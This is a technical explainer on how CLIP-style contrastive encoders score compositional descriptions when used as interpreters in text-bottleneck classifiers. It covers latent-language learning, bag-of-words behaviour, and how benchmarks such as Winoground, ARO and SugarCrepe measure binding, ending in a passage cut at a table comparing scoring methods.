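# How CLIP-style encoders read compositional descriptions in text-bottleneck classifiers

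## Classifiers that decide only through a written description

A text-bottleneck classifier learns a visual concept from a few example pictures, describes the concept in a sentence, and then classifies new pictures only by how well they match that sentence. The design appeals to people who want to know what a classifier has learned, because they can read everything it took from the examples in one English sentence.

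Such a classifier depends on a second model, the interpreter, which takes an image and a description and scores how well they match. Researchers at first trained interpreters for this purpose, but they can now use CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021 and which can score any image against any caption. Compositional descriptions are difficult because their meaning depends on how the words fit together. "A red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" contain the same words but describe different scenes. If the interpreter scores both alike, the classifier will make the same error, and someone reading the description won't be able to see it.

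### Learning with latent language

The method comes from *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017). The three researchers knew of no earlier work that treated learning in general as a search over natural-language strings. They started from the problem that ordinary neural networks have trouble learning from few examples. Training adjusts a network's very large number of weights to minimize the total error on the examples. With four or five examples, a great many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and most of them fail on the next picture.

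Andreas and colleagues therefore fixed the weights in advance and left only a sentence to learn. Their interpreter f(x; w) returns the probability that image x matches description w. It gets its weights in a pretraining phase, on other concepts for which both pictures and descriptions are available. Learning a new concept then means solving

$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w \in \Sigma^{*}} \sum_{j} L\big(f(x_j; w),\, y_j\big)$$

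Here Σ* is the set of all strings, the x_j are the example images, and y_j is the correct answer for each. L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the interpreter gives less probability to the correct answer. The solution w* is the string that gives the lowest loss on the examples, and the prediction for a new image x is f(x; w*).

There are too many possible strings to try them all, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't work because strings are discrete. Andreas and colleagues instead used a proposal model, q, which is similar to an image captioner but writes one caption for a whole set of pictures. For each new concept, they drew ten candidate sentences from q, scored each with the interpreter, f, and kept the one with the lowest loss. The interpreter then did all the classifying using that sentence.

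One of their comparison systems makes the bottleneck easy to see. Both it and the interpreter turn an image into a vector (a list of 512 numbers), multiply it entry by entry with a second vector, add up the products, and squash the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

- comparison system: σ(average of the example images' vectors · vector of the new image)
- interpreter: σ(vector of the sentence w · vector of the new image)

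The two formulas differ only in the first vector. An average of image vectors can encode anything the examples happen to share, whether or not it can be named, while the sentence vector encodes only what the words determine. The dataset for this experiment contains 2,643 distinct captions, so choosing one conveys only about 11.4 bits.

That dataset came from ShapeWorld, a generator of artificial scenes. Each picture shows four or five shapes, each with one of eight colours and one of eight forms. Each concept is a spatial relation between two shapes, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle". The learner receives four pictures that fit the concept and must decide whether a fifth also fits. The fifth picture fits in half of the problems. Andreas and colleagues used 9,000 concepts with descriptions for pretraining and 1,000 more, without descriptions, for the test. Half of the validation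 and test problems involved a concept absent from pretraining.

| System | What represents the new concept | New concepts, validation (%) | All concepts, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Multitask | a vector fitted to the examples | 49 | 59 |
| Meta | the average of the example vectors | 62 | 64 |
| Meta+Joint | the same average, with caption-writing as extra training | 69 | 64 |
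| Latent language | an inferred sentence | 72 | 70 |
| Latent language, true description supplied | the correct sentence | 80 | 78 |

The bottleneck system scored 70% on the test, against 64% for the best baseline. When given the true description (bottom row), it still got 22% of the pictures wrong, whereas a person with the same description and a clear view of the shapes should make hardly any mistakes. Since the description was correct, these errors come from the interpreter, not the search, though the figure does not separate errors in vision from errors in handling the description.

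Andreas and colleagues remark that the inferred descriptions "rarely match the ground truth", even though the predictions were often right. In one of their uncurated examples, the true concept was "a white ellipse is to the left of a green cross" and the system wrote "a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse", which means the same. In another, the true concept was "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse" and the system wrote "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle". That description is false of the concept, yet the system classified the fifth picture correctly. Andreas and colleagues point to ambiguity in the description language and to cases where part of a caption is enough, such as knowing only that the concept involves a circle.

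Another reason to expect loose descriptions is that all four examples are positive. Any sentence that scores high on all four has a low loss, even if it also fits many other pictures. Only the proposal model's learned tendency to write captions like those in the pretraining data favors a specific sentence.

Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, reran the method to test whether the bottleneck helps. On ShapeWorld it scored 66.6%, against 60.6% for a baseline without language, which is about the same gap as before. On photographs of birds, where the task was to pick one of five species after seeing one example of each, it scored 54.0%, below the baseline's 58.0%. A third system was trained to predict descriptions from the image vectors but wrote none at test time. It scored at least as well as the bottleneck system on ShapeWorld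 (67.3%) and clearly better on birds (61.2%). Mu and colleagues conclude that the gain probably comes from the effect of language on the image vectors, and that the bottleneck itself can do harm. Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to make a classifier decide through a sentence. A better reason is that people can read the sentence, but this applies only if the sentence accurately describes how the classifier behaves.

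In the same experiments, Mu and colleagues shuffled the words inside each training caption. Their third system lost accuracy on birds but hardly any on ShapeWorld, a dataset built entirely out of spatial relations. They suggest that the model could often infer the relation from the shapes that recur in the examples. The shuffling tested captions as training material, not how an interpreter handles a finished sentence, but it shows that a model can score well on relational concepts without relying on word order.

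### The contrastive encoder

In the 2017 system, one network turned the sentence into a vector and another turned the image into a vector. The two interacted only through a dot product of these vectors, the multiply-and-add operation above. CLIP uses the same design at a much larger scale. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained a pair of networks on 400 million images from the internet, paired with their accompanying text. Such a model is called a contrastive encoder, or dual encoder.

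The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It takes at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model uses only its output at the end-of-text marker. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches. Neither encoder receives the other's input. A final linear map converts each encoder's output to a vector of the same size, 512 numbers in the smaller vision-transformer versions. The model then scales both vectors to length one, giving an image vector u and a text vector v, and compares them only through their dot product u · v. This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

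Training proceeds in batches. CLIP's batches held 32,768 image–text pairs, and for every batch the model computes the cosine of each image with each text. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the loss, which in the present notation is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right)$$

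N is the number of pairs in the batch, and u_i and v_i are the vectors of the i-th image and its own text. The positive number t, which the model learns along with its other parameters, scales the cosines before they are exponentiated. The first fraction has the term for image i and its own text in the numerator and the terms for image i and all N texts in the denominator, so it behaves like the probability of picking the right caption for the image. The second fraction is the corresponding probability of picking the right image for the caption. The loss is the negative average of the logarithms of these fractions over both directions and all pairs, so it falls as the correct matches become more probable. A model that guessed evenly among 32,768 captions would have a loss of about 10.4.

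The loss assumes that each image's text is unrelated to every other image in the batch. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy and imperfect, since two photographs of dogs may well be in the same batch.

The scale t strongly affects the probabilities the trained model gives. The released CLIP multiplies cosines by 100. If two captions have cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 with an image, the first gets a probability of about 99.3%. If the cosines are 0.300 and 0.299, it gets about 52.5%. CLIP can therefore strongly favor one caption because of a small difference in angle, but it gives two captions almost equal probabilities when their vectors are nearly the same.

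### CLIP in the interpreter's place

A text-bottleneck classifier built around CLIP keeps the search from *Learning with Latent Language* but uses CLIP as the interpreter. A model proposes sentences, CLIP scores the example images against each one, and the sentence that best fits the examples is used to classify new images. This requires no pretraining on annotated concepts, and CLIP's vocabulary comes from web text, whereas the 2017 interpreter had a vocabulary of 30 words. CLIP's cosine similarities can be turned into decisions in two ways.

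In the more common method, each class has a sentence, and the image is assigned to the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with it. Radford and colleagues used this method to classify images without any training examples, inserting class names into the template "A photo of a {label}." They observe that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier, since each sentence vector serves as the row of weights for one class. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents the procedure this way.

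The other way is to set a threshold on a single description, so that the image counts as an instance if u · v exceeds some value τ. The ShapeWorld task requires this because it has one concept and a yes-or-no answer, but CLIP is less suited to it. Adding the same constant to every score in a batch doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels from both fractions. Training therefore depends only on how scores compare within a batch, and no particular score has a fixed meaning. The user has to choose τ from data, and four positive examples don't show how non-matching images score.

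Zhai and colleagues' own model, SigLIP, comes closer to the original interpreter. It judges every image–text pair separately, as a match or a mismatch, with the probability

$$P(\text{match}) = \sigma(t\,u\cdot v + b)$$

Apart from the scale t, the learned offset b and the unit-length vectors, this is the formula of Andreas and colleagues. Its natural threshold is one half, but that is probably too strict for a task in which half the images match. In a training batch of about 32,000 pairs, the size Zhai and colleagues recommend, each image is compared with one true caption and tens of thousands of false ones. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that people who classify with SigLIP usually go back to comparing candidate descriptions.

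Some existing systems already follow all or part of this recipe. In *Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose prompts, measured how well a frozen image-text model classified with each, and told the language model which had done well and which badly so that it could improve them. With one example image per class, the resulting prompts beat CoOp, a method that tunes numerical vectors instead of words, by an average of 1.5% over 11 datasets. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reviews other classifiers that attach several descriptions from a language model to each class name. *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026) asks its language model for phrases that are "easy for CLIP to parse" and, if possible, no longer than six words, apparently on the assumption that some English phrasings suit CLIP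 better than others.

High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses words with their ordinary meanings. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies a related design in which one model writes an instruction and another carries it out. In the simplest game, the first model sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue", and the second pushes a button. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, so a pair that swaps the meanings of the two messages can still earn full marks. Jacob and colleagues prove that joint training leads to this swap from a specific range of starting points, even when the second model begins with the correct meanings. They also prove that training on several tasks at once prevents it in this game.

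A frozen CLIP cannot drift in this way, because nobody trains it together with the proposal model. But the search for a sentence has the same problem, because it selects a sentence by the scores it produces on the examples, regardless of what it means in English. If the search settles on "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere", every later prediction passes through those words. But the score may not depend on whether the cube is the red object and the one on the left, even though anyone who reads the sentence will assume it does.

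## What it means to read a description as a bag of words

A bag of words records which words a text contains and how often, but not their order. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) applied the phrase to models such as CLIP after finding that these models often failed to score a true caption higher than the same caption with its parts swapped. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) defined the tendency as treating an image or a text as an unordered set of concepts.

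An interpreter that reads a description as a bag of words scores "a red cube and a blue sphere" by how much red, blue, cube and sphere it finds in the picture. Its score drops if the sphere is missing, but not if the cube is blue and the sphere is red.

### A toy interpreter

A very small interpreter shows how this happens. Give the words "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" the unit vectors r, b, c and s, all at right angles to each other. Ignore "a" and "and". A caption's vector is the sum of its word vectors, scaled to length one, and an image's vector is the same kind of sum over the colours and shapes in the picture. For the caption "a red cube and a blue sphere" and a picture of that scene,

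$$v = u = \tfrac{1}{2}(r + c + b + s), \qquad u \cdot v = 1$$

The swapped caption, "a blue cube and a red sphere", is built from the same four vectors, so it also scores 1.0. A picture of the red cube alone has the vector (r + c)/√2 and scores 0.71 with either caption. If "green" has its own vector at right angles to the other four, the caption "a red cube and a green sphere" scores 0.75 with the original picture. This interpreter therefore detects presence, since the score drops by 0.29 for a missing object and by 0.25 for a wrong colour, but it does not detect binding, since exchanging the colours leaves the score unchanged.

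Descriptions of a single object have the same problem. "A red cube" scores 0.71 with a picture of a red sphere and a blue cube, but only 0.58 with a picture that does contain a red cube, along with a blue sphere and a green cone. Any threshold that accepts the second picture also accepts the first.

The zero cost of a swap doesn't depend on the details of the toy. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves a result called pairing-blind collapse, which concerns the swap margin M, the score of an image with its true caption minus its score with the swapped one:

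$$M = u \cdot v_{\text{true}} - u \cdot v_{\text{swap}} = u \cdot (v_{\text{true}} - v_{\text{swap}})$$

If the text vector depends only on which words the caption contains, the two text vectors are equal and the bracket is zero. M is then zero for every u, whatever the image encoder, vector length or amount of training, so choosing between the two captions is no better than chance.

An image encoder that ignores pairing gives the same u to the picture of the red cube and blue sphere and to the picture of the blue cube and red sphere. As Lo shows, the swap margins of the two pictures then add up to zero. The interpreter may well score one caption higher, but it will be the same caption for both pictures, so the interpreter is right about at most one of them. This could look like binding in a test that uses only one of the pictures.

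An encoder that adds up vectors can tell the true caption from the swapped one if it adds a vector for each adjective-noun pair, but not if it adds one for each word. If "red cube" and "blue sphere" each had its own vector, at right angles to those for "blue cube" and "red sphere", the true caption would still score 1.0 and the swapped one would score 0.

### Three strengths of the behaviour

"CLIP is a bag of words" can mean three things. In the strongest sense, the text vector is identical for any order of the same words, as in the toy. In a weaker sense, the text vectors differ but the scores against images barely do. In the weakest, the scores differ, but too little or too unreliably to decide cases. Two changes to the toy produce the weaker forms:

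| How the toy builds its vectors | Distance between the two text vectors | Score of true caption | Score of swapped caption | Swap margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the words | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| In captions, words for the second object count 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0 |
| Captions and images also include each colour–shape pair, at weight 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

In the middle row, the text encoder is sensitive to word order because it gives later words less weight. The swap therefore moves the text vector, but in a direction that doesn't affect its match with the image. Changing the description to "a blue sphere and a red cube", which is true of the picture, moves the text vector even further, by 0.22.

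In the bottom row, text and image share some information about pairing, but the swap margin is only 0.005, about a fiftieth of the drop in score from a wrong colour. With CLIP's multiplier of 100, the true caption would get a probability of 62%. That is enough to pick the right caption, but any larger incidental influence on the score, such as the size of an object, could reverse the result.

These forms require different evidence. Measuring the distance between text vectors can refute the strongest one. Lo measured the distance between captions and their colour swaps in 18 text encoders, using 675 sets of two objects and two colours. The average distance ranged from 0.195 to 0.321 across models and was 0.237 for CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller released versions, so no deployed encoder in the sample was a pure bag of words. This distance is also an upper limit on M, and it leaves ample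 room for a correct decision, since a margin of 0.03 would give CLIP's true caption a 95% probability. But the swap margin can still be zero at a distance like this, as the middle row of the table shows.

Researchers can also test what a text vector contains by trying to reconstruct the caption from it. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model to do this from the text vector alone. With CLIP-type encoders, it reproduced on average 34% of captions exactly when word order matters little ("a cat and a dog") and 15.8% when it matters more. With a vector made for reconstruction, the figure was 92.9% over most of the same material, so a single vector can hold this information. If the model can reconstruct both a caption and its word-swapped version, their vectors must differ. A failure is harder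 to interpret, because the model may have missed something unrelated to word order. Kamath and colleagues also compared their results with tests on images and concluded that recoverable text information is necessary but not sufficient for correct matching.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen vectors, is similarly limited, because its success doesn't show that the interpreter uses the information the probe detects. If a text vector depended only on which words were in the caption, and both pairings of colour and object were equally common, a probe predicting the cube's colour in a two-colour caption could not exceed 50% accuracy. Koishigarina and colleagues found that probes on CLIP's text vectors are almost always right. As a check, they trained another encoder only to register which attributes occur, and a probe on its text vectors still reached 85%. Networks of this kind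 apparently retain some information about arrangement even when their training doesn't require it.

Testing the scores requires images. The usual test is a forced choice between a true caption and its swap, and it records only whether M is positive. Accuracy near 50% establishes the weakest form of the claim, that the scores cannot decide such cases. It doesn't establish that the scores are nearly equal, because large margins with a random sign would give the same accuracy. Showing that they are nearly equal requires reporting the size of the margins and comparing it with the drop in score caused by, say, a wrong colour.

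Shuffled captions provide less direct evidence. Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the words of every caption in two standard photo collections and found that most models matched images and captions almost as well as before. A model can therefore do the matching task without word order. But the competing captions in these collections mostly name different things, so the result doesn't show how a model would choose between two captions with the same words.

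### The human standard

Calling any of this a fault requires a standard of correct reading. Truth conditions provide one. Young, Lai and colleagues (2014), in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, define the visual denotation of a sentence s as the set of images that it truthfully describes:

$$[\![s]\!] = \{\, i \in U \mid s \text{ is a truthful description of } i \,\}$$

U is the set of images under consideration. The idea adapts a tradition in semantics in which the meaning of a sentence is the set of situations where it is true. Young and colleagues restricted it to sentences without negation, but it extends naturally to negated ones, so "there is no dog" denotes the images in U without a dog.

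An interpreter f reads a description as a person would if it meets two requirements. First, f(i; s) should be higher than f(j; s) whenever description s is true of image i and false of image j. Second, paraphrasing should barely change the score, so f(i; s) and f(i; s′) should be about equal whenever s and s′ have the same denotation.

The first requirement concerns how different images score against one sentence, which is what a yes-or-no classifier needs. It doesn't specify how to rank two true sentences for one image. "A red cube" and "a red cube and a blue sphere" are both true of the same picture, but the toy scores them 0.71 and 1.0. Lo treats the shorter caption as describing a different scene, by the convention that a caption lists everything in the picture. Ordinary descriptions don't have to list everything, so someone who reads "a red cube" as the definition of a class will expect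 it to cover pictures that also contain other things.

Captions written by people only approximate denotations. Young and colleagues estimated denotations from 31,783 photographs with five captions each, and found 251 images for "soccer player", 234 for "play soccer" and 119 for "soccer game". They note that such sets are probably incomplete. An image is missing if nobody described it in those words, even if the words are true of it.

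CLIP-type encoders also have trouble with the paraphrase requirement. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, used 190 queries to search about a million video frames, then changed the wording and compared the rankings. Synonyms and paraphrases left very little overlap between the old and new results. Even adding a full stop to the end of a query changed the ranking. A pure bag of concepts would have ignored the full stop, and it would also have ignored synonym changes if it treated synonyms as one concept. Real encoders are therefore less orderly than the toy model, since they can respond to changes that preserve the meaning and miss changes that reverse it.

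### Cases that test the definition

"A man riding a horse" contains a relation, but anyone given only the words "man", "riding" and "horse" would guess the right arrangement. An interpreter that reads only the words may therefore classify every photograph correctly, because the collection U contains no horse riding a man, and so no image on which the two readings disagree. Such a description is safe to use on ordinary photographs, but success with it is no evidence that the interpreter reads the relation. "A man following a dog" is different, because either can follow the other in ordinary photographs. Whether bag-of-words behaviour does harm thus depends on the images as well as the sentence. A cartoon or a generated picture, for example, can show a horse riding a man.

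Yuksekgonul and colleagues scramble "the grass is eating the horse" into "eating the grass horse the". The result is not a sentence and has no truth conditions, and Lo leaves such scrambles out of the formal definition of a false caption because they describe no scene. People can often still guess what the writer meant, and would match the string to a picture of a horse and grass, so a high score for it is not a failure by the human standard. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also use a shuffle that swaps only nouns and adjectives, so that a blue ball behind a green chair becomes a green ball. That caption is grammatical and false, and an interpreter that still gives it a high score has missed a real difference in meaning.

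Word order can also change without affecting truth. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue sphere and a red cube" differ at most in emphasis, so they should get the same score. Lo points out that this harmless reordering uses exactly the same words as the harmful colour swap. An encoder that ignores order treats both as equivalent to the original description, which is correct for the reordering but wrong for the colour swap. To tell them apart, an encoder has to register which words belong together.

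An encoder can therefore be sensitive to order without reading structure. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) swapped the first two sentences of long photo captions, which left the captions true. Matching got worse for all four models they tested, by 8.5% for SigLIP 2, a successor of SigLIP. It also got worse when they put "This is a photo." in front of the captions. The encoders give more weight to early text, much like the middle row of the toy table. *TIE* (2026) found a related bias in image generators that use CLIP's text encoder, although these generators use the outputs for individual tokens rather than the single caption vector.

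### Faults that look similar

An interpreter can confuse a caption with its swap for reasons other than bag-of-words behaviour, such as overweighting nouns. If colours counted only 0.3 as much as shapes in the toy, for captions and images alike, changing "blue" to "green" would lower the similarity by 0.04 instead of 0.25. The swap would still not lower it, but a caption naming an absent colour would now score almost as high as the correct one. Koishigarina and colleagues mention such a bias towards objects, which earlier work traced to how often captions name them. Replacing a colour with one that isn't in the picture reveals this bias. Other words still matter, however. When Tran and Rossetto cut their queries down to nouns or keywords, the rankings changed more than when they shuffled the remaining words.

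The image encoder may also miss a detail. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) breaks CLIP's image vectors down into weighted concepts, and in one example "dog" drops out of the leading concepts when the dog moves from the centre of the picture to the edge. If an object is missing from the image vector, reading the caption more accurately can't make up for it. Comparing the scores of a caption that names only the dog on pictures with and without one would show the problem.

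A third possibility is that the encoder has no usable meaning for a particular word. If that word is "left", the encoder will score "a cube to the left of a sphere" and "a cube to the right of a sphere" alike. Even a bag-of-words reader could in principle tell these captions apart, because they contain different words. Pairing-blind collapse applies instead to captions that contain the same words, such as "a cube to the left of a sphere" and "a sphere to the left of a cube". Kamath and colleagues built their image test from captions that differ in one word, such as "before" and "after", so a failure there may come from the word itself rather than the arrangement. Negation is similar, since "no" adds a word without reordering the others.

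Bag-of-words behaviour is the likely diagnosis only when an interpreter fails to distinguish a caption from its rearrangement but passes two simpler checks on the same material. It must detect each object and each attribute when a caption names it alone, and it must lower the score when a caption names something absent.

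## How the tests are built and what a score on them shows

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of whether a model can tell a caption from its rearrangement. It has 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions. The two captions contain the same words, or in some items the same parts of words, in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Four specialists wrote the captions and searched the Getty Images library for a photograph to fit each one.

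### Three scores from four numbers

Let s_ij be the score of image i with caption j, where image 1 belongs with caption 1 and image 2 with caption 2. Each item yields four such numbers, and Thrush and colleagues define three pass-or-fail scores on them:

- **Text score:** each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one (s₁₁ > s₁₂ and s₂₂ > s₂₁).
- **Image score:** each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other one (s₁₁ > s₂₁ and s₂₂ > s₁₂).
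- **Group score:** the item passes both.

A model that gives four independent random scores passes the text score 25% of the time, because it must win two comparisons that share no numbers, each with a probability of one half. The same holds for the image score. An item passes the group score exactly when s₁₁ and s₂₂ are the two highest of the four numbers. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders, so chance is 16.7%. Multiplying the text and image probabilities would give the wrong answer, because both scores use the same four numbers.

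| | Text (%) | Image (%) | Group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Best other model in each column | 38.00 | 20.50 | 14.50 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

The human figures come from crowd workers who saw one image and one caption at a time and answered whether the two matched. This gave them no more information than the models had. At least ten people judged each of the 1,600 combinations, and the score was the share who said yes.

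CLIP's image score is less than half of what random numbers would achieve. This doesn't mean that CLIP knows the answer and reverses it, because an encoder's four scores are not unrelated. Suppose it gives the mug item these cosines:

| | "a mug in some grass" | "some grass in a mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a mug in grass | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Photograph of grass in a mug | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Each photograph scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, so the item passes the text score. But both captions score higher with the first photograph, perhaps because it shows the mug and the grass more clearly, so the item fails the image score. An encoder that always gave one photograph in each pair a higher score, whatever the caption, would get exactly half of the comparisons between photographs right and have an image score of zero. Thrush and colleagues suspect this pattern in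 items whose two photographs come from the same series, where CLIP's image score is 0.

### What else the items require

Winoground also tests abilities other than reading word order. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan, Berry et al., 2022) reviews all 400 items and tags those with some other complication. An item can have several tags.

| Tag | Items | What complicates the item |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compositional | 30 | The swapped words belong to a compound or an idiom, such as "banana split" |
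| Ambiguously correct | 46 | Judged alone, a caption fits both images or does not quite fit either |
| Visually difficult | 38 | The deciding detail is small, blurred or in the background |
| Unusual image | 56 | The picture is unrealistic or very rare |
| Unusual text | 50 | The wording is awkward, as in "the water rests below the sail" |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | The answer needs common sense or knowledge, such as which animals are cold-blooded |
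| No tag | 171 | |

More than half of the items (229) involve something besides plain composition. Most of the tags mark something that makes an item harder, but the non-compositional items may be easier because the swapped words name different things in the two captions. They are the only group on which CLIP beat chance on all three scores. CLIP's image and group scores were 0 on the visually difficult items, possibly because its image encoder could not make out the detail.

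Diwan and colleagues also used CLIP to search all 800 photographs for the one that fits each caption. The correct photograph was among the top two results for 54.4% of the captions. An encoder can achieve this without telling an item's two photographs apart, since it can return both. For the other 45.6%, CLIP ranked at least one photograph from an unrelated item above the correct one, and word order can hardly be the main reason for that.

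CLIP still did poorly on the 171 untagged items, so the complications can't be the only cause of its failure. The overlap in wording isn't the whole problem either. When Diwan and colleagues added paraphrases of each caption to the scoring, so that the two sides no longer shared all their words, CLIP's group score rose only from 9.50% to 9.75%. They conclude that the main difficulty is probably connecting distinctions in the text with the image. A low Winoground score is therefore good evidence that an encoder fails on these items, but only the untagged ones give a fairly clean measure of composition.

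### Comparing images or comparing captions

A finished text-bottleneck classifier with one description scores every image against the same text vector. It works if the images that fit the description score higher than those that don't, which is the comparison in Winoground's image score. The search for a description instead compares candidate sentences on a fixed set of example images, as in Winoground's text score.

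If the encoder misranks captions for an image, the search may settle on a false sentence, and the reader learns the wrong concept. If it misranks images for a caption, the classifier will accept pictures that the sentence rules out, even if the sentence is correct. In the mug example, the search would choose the right sentence for either photograph. But a classifier that used "some grass in a mug" would score the wrong photograph higher, so any threshold that accepted the right one would also accept the wrong one.

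Classifiers that have a sentence for each class also compare captions when they predict, so the text direction matters twice for them. A classifier with a single description and a threshold has to separate all the images that fit the description from all the others. Even a perfect image score would not show that it can, because the score only measures whether the encoder ranks two particular images correctly for each caption.

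Most of the large tests cover only the direction that the search uses, keeping the image fixed and changing the caption. These include ARO (for attribution, relation and order), which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced along with the bag-of-words diagnosis, and two tests from 2023, CREPE and SugarCrepe. With this design, researchers can produce thousands of false captions without finding a photograph for each. But Delisle and Perona (2026) point out in *CompoSET* that such a test never includes the picture that the false caption would describe, so it can't show whether the image vector would differ for that picture.

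A model's success at choosing captions doesn't reliably predict its success at choosing images. Every model that Thrush and colleagues tested had a higher text score than image score, and CLIP's text score was nearly three times its image score. CLoVe is an encoder trained on false captions made by slightly changing true ones. Among the 22 encoders that Delisle and Perona compared, it had the highest score on SugarCrepe, 84.9%, and the lowest group score on Winoground, 4.8%.

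### Captions that are recognizable without the image

Another weakness of tests that only compare captions is that the true caption may stand out by itself. ARO's order tests set a true caption against four scrambled versions of it, so random guessing would score 20%. But the scrambled versions usually read like nonsense, so anyone could reject them without seeing the picture.

*Whispers from the Neighbors* (Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri, 2026) measured how often a model could pick the correct caption without seeing the image. It used GPT-2 large, a text-only language model from 2019, and selected the caption to which the model assigned the highest probability. This caption was correct 97.4% of the time on the order test built from the COCO photo collection and 98.4% of the time on the one built from Flickr30K. Six contrastive encoders that did receive the images averaged 31.1% and 38.1%. GPT-2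 also did better than the encoders on ARO's tests of attributes and relations. The SugarCrepe paper had already shown that text-only models could solve many earlier tests, including CREPE.

A high score on ARO is therefore evidence that a model connects the caption with the image only if the model has no way to learn which captions are fluent. This is a particular problem for captioning models, because a network trained to predict the next word of a caption also learns what captions usually look like, as GPT-2 does for text in general. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023), Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues trained a network to write captions word by word and used the probability it gives to a caption as the match score. They report record results on ARO and SugarCrepe and take them as a sign that the model doesn't treat captions as bags of words. They also note that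 the later words of a caption can increasingly be predicted from the earlier ones. Their ARO result therefore needs to be compared with the score the same decoder gets without the image.

Low scores from ordinary contrastive encoders are easier to interpret than high scores from encoders retrained on scrambled captions. Ordinary encoders train on real captions and rarely see a scrambled one, so their training does little to push scrambled text away from images. With retraining, the text encoder can learn to give ill-formed sentences a vector that matches no image well, and it will then pass the order test without comparing the sentence with the picture. Detecting ill-formed sentences would help little in the search for a description, since the proposal model writes fluent candidates anyway.

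SugarCrepe was designed to remove these cues. According to Delisle and Perona, it uses more fluent false captions, human filtering, and adversarial refinement, which discards items until text-only cues no longer favour the true caption. GPT-2 could no longer pick out the true caption by its fluency, scoring 44.4% when guessing between two captions would be expected to score 50%. Vo and colleagues found that a weaker cue remains. When they chose whichever caption was more similar to the captions of a random other image, they were right about 63% of the time. True captions apparently still resemble other human captions more than the false ones do.

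CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 78.6% on SugarCrepe, much higher than on Winoground, but SugarCrepe requires only one comparison per item. Many of its false captions also replace or add a word instead of swapping two. A model that ignores word order can reject a caption that names something absent from the image, so the overall score doesn't measure binding alone.

SugarCrepe++ (2024) adds hard positives, which are captions worded differently but still true of the image. Both true captions should score higher than the false one. This also tests the paraphrase requirement, because an encoder that lowers the score for any change in wording will lower it for the true rewording too. Random scores would meet this rule a third of the time, since the false caption has to come last of three. Delisle and Perona list chance as 50%, the rate for a single comparison, so their figures may come from a more lenient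 rule. Even so, CLoVe drops from first place on SugarCrepe to last on SugarCrepe++, where it scores 56.1% and the plain CLIP of the same size scores 65.5%. Training on small changes seems to have made CLoVe sensitive to changes in wording, even those that keep the meaning.

### Scoring the best joint assignment

Low scores can also come from the way an item is scored. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score underestimates what models can do. They propose to compare the two possible ways of assigning the captions to the images, and to count an item as correct if the true assignment has the higher total:

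$$s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}$$

There are only two assignments, so chance is 50%. For a contrastive encoder with image vectors u and text vectors v, moving everything to one side and factoring gives

$$D = (u_1 - u_2)\cdot(v_1 - v_2) > 0$$

This asks whether the difference between the images points in roughly the same direction as the difference between the captions. D is also the sum of the item's two swap margins, one for each image. Rewriting the older scores in the same way shows what they demand in addition:

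- The text score requires D > |(u₁ + u₂)·(v₁ − v₂)|.
- The image score requires D > |(u₁ − u₂)·(v₁ + v₂)|.

The right-hand side of the first line measures how much higher one caption scores than the other across both images. In the second line, it measures how much higher one image scores than the other across both captions. In the mug example, D is 0.02, the two captions score equally overall, and the first image scores 0.06 higher overall than the second. The example therefore passes the matching and text scores but fails the image score.

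On Winoground the change of scoring makes a large difference:

| Model | Group score (%) | Matching score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00 | 69.50 |
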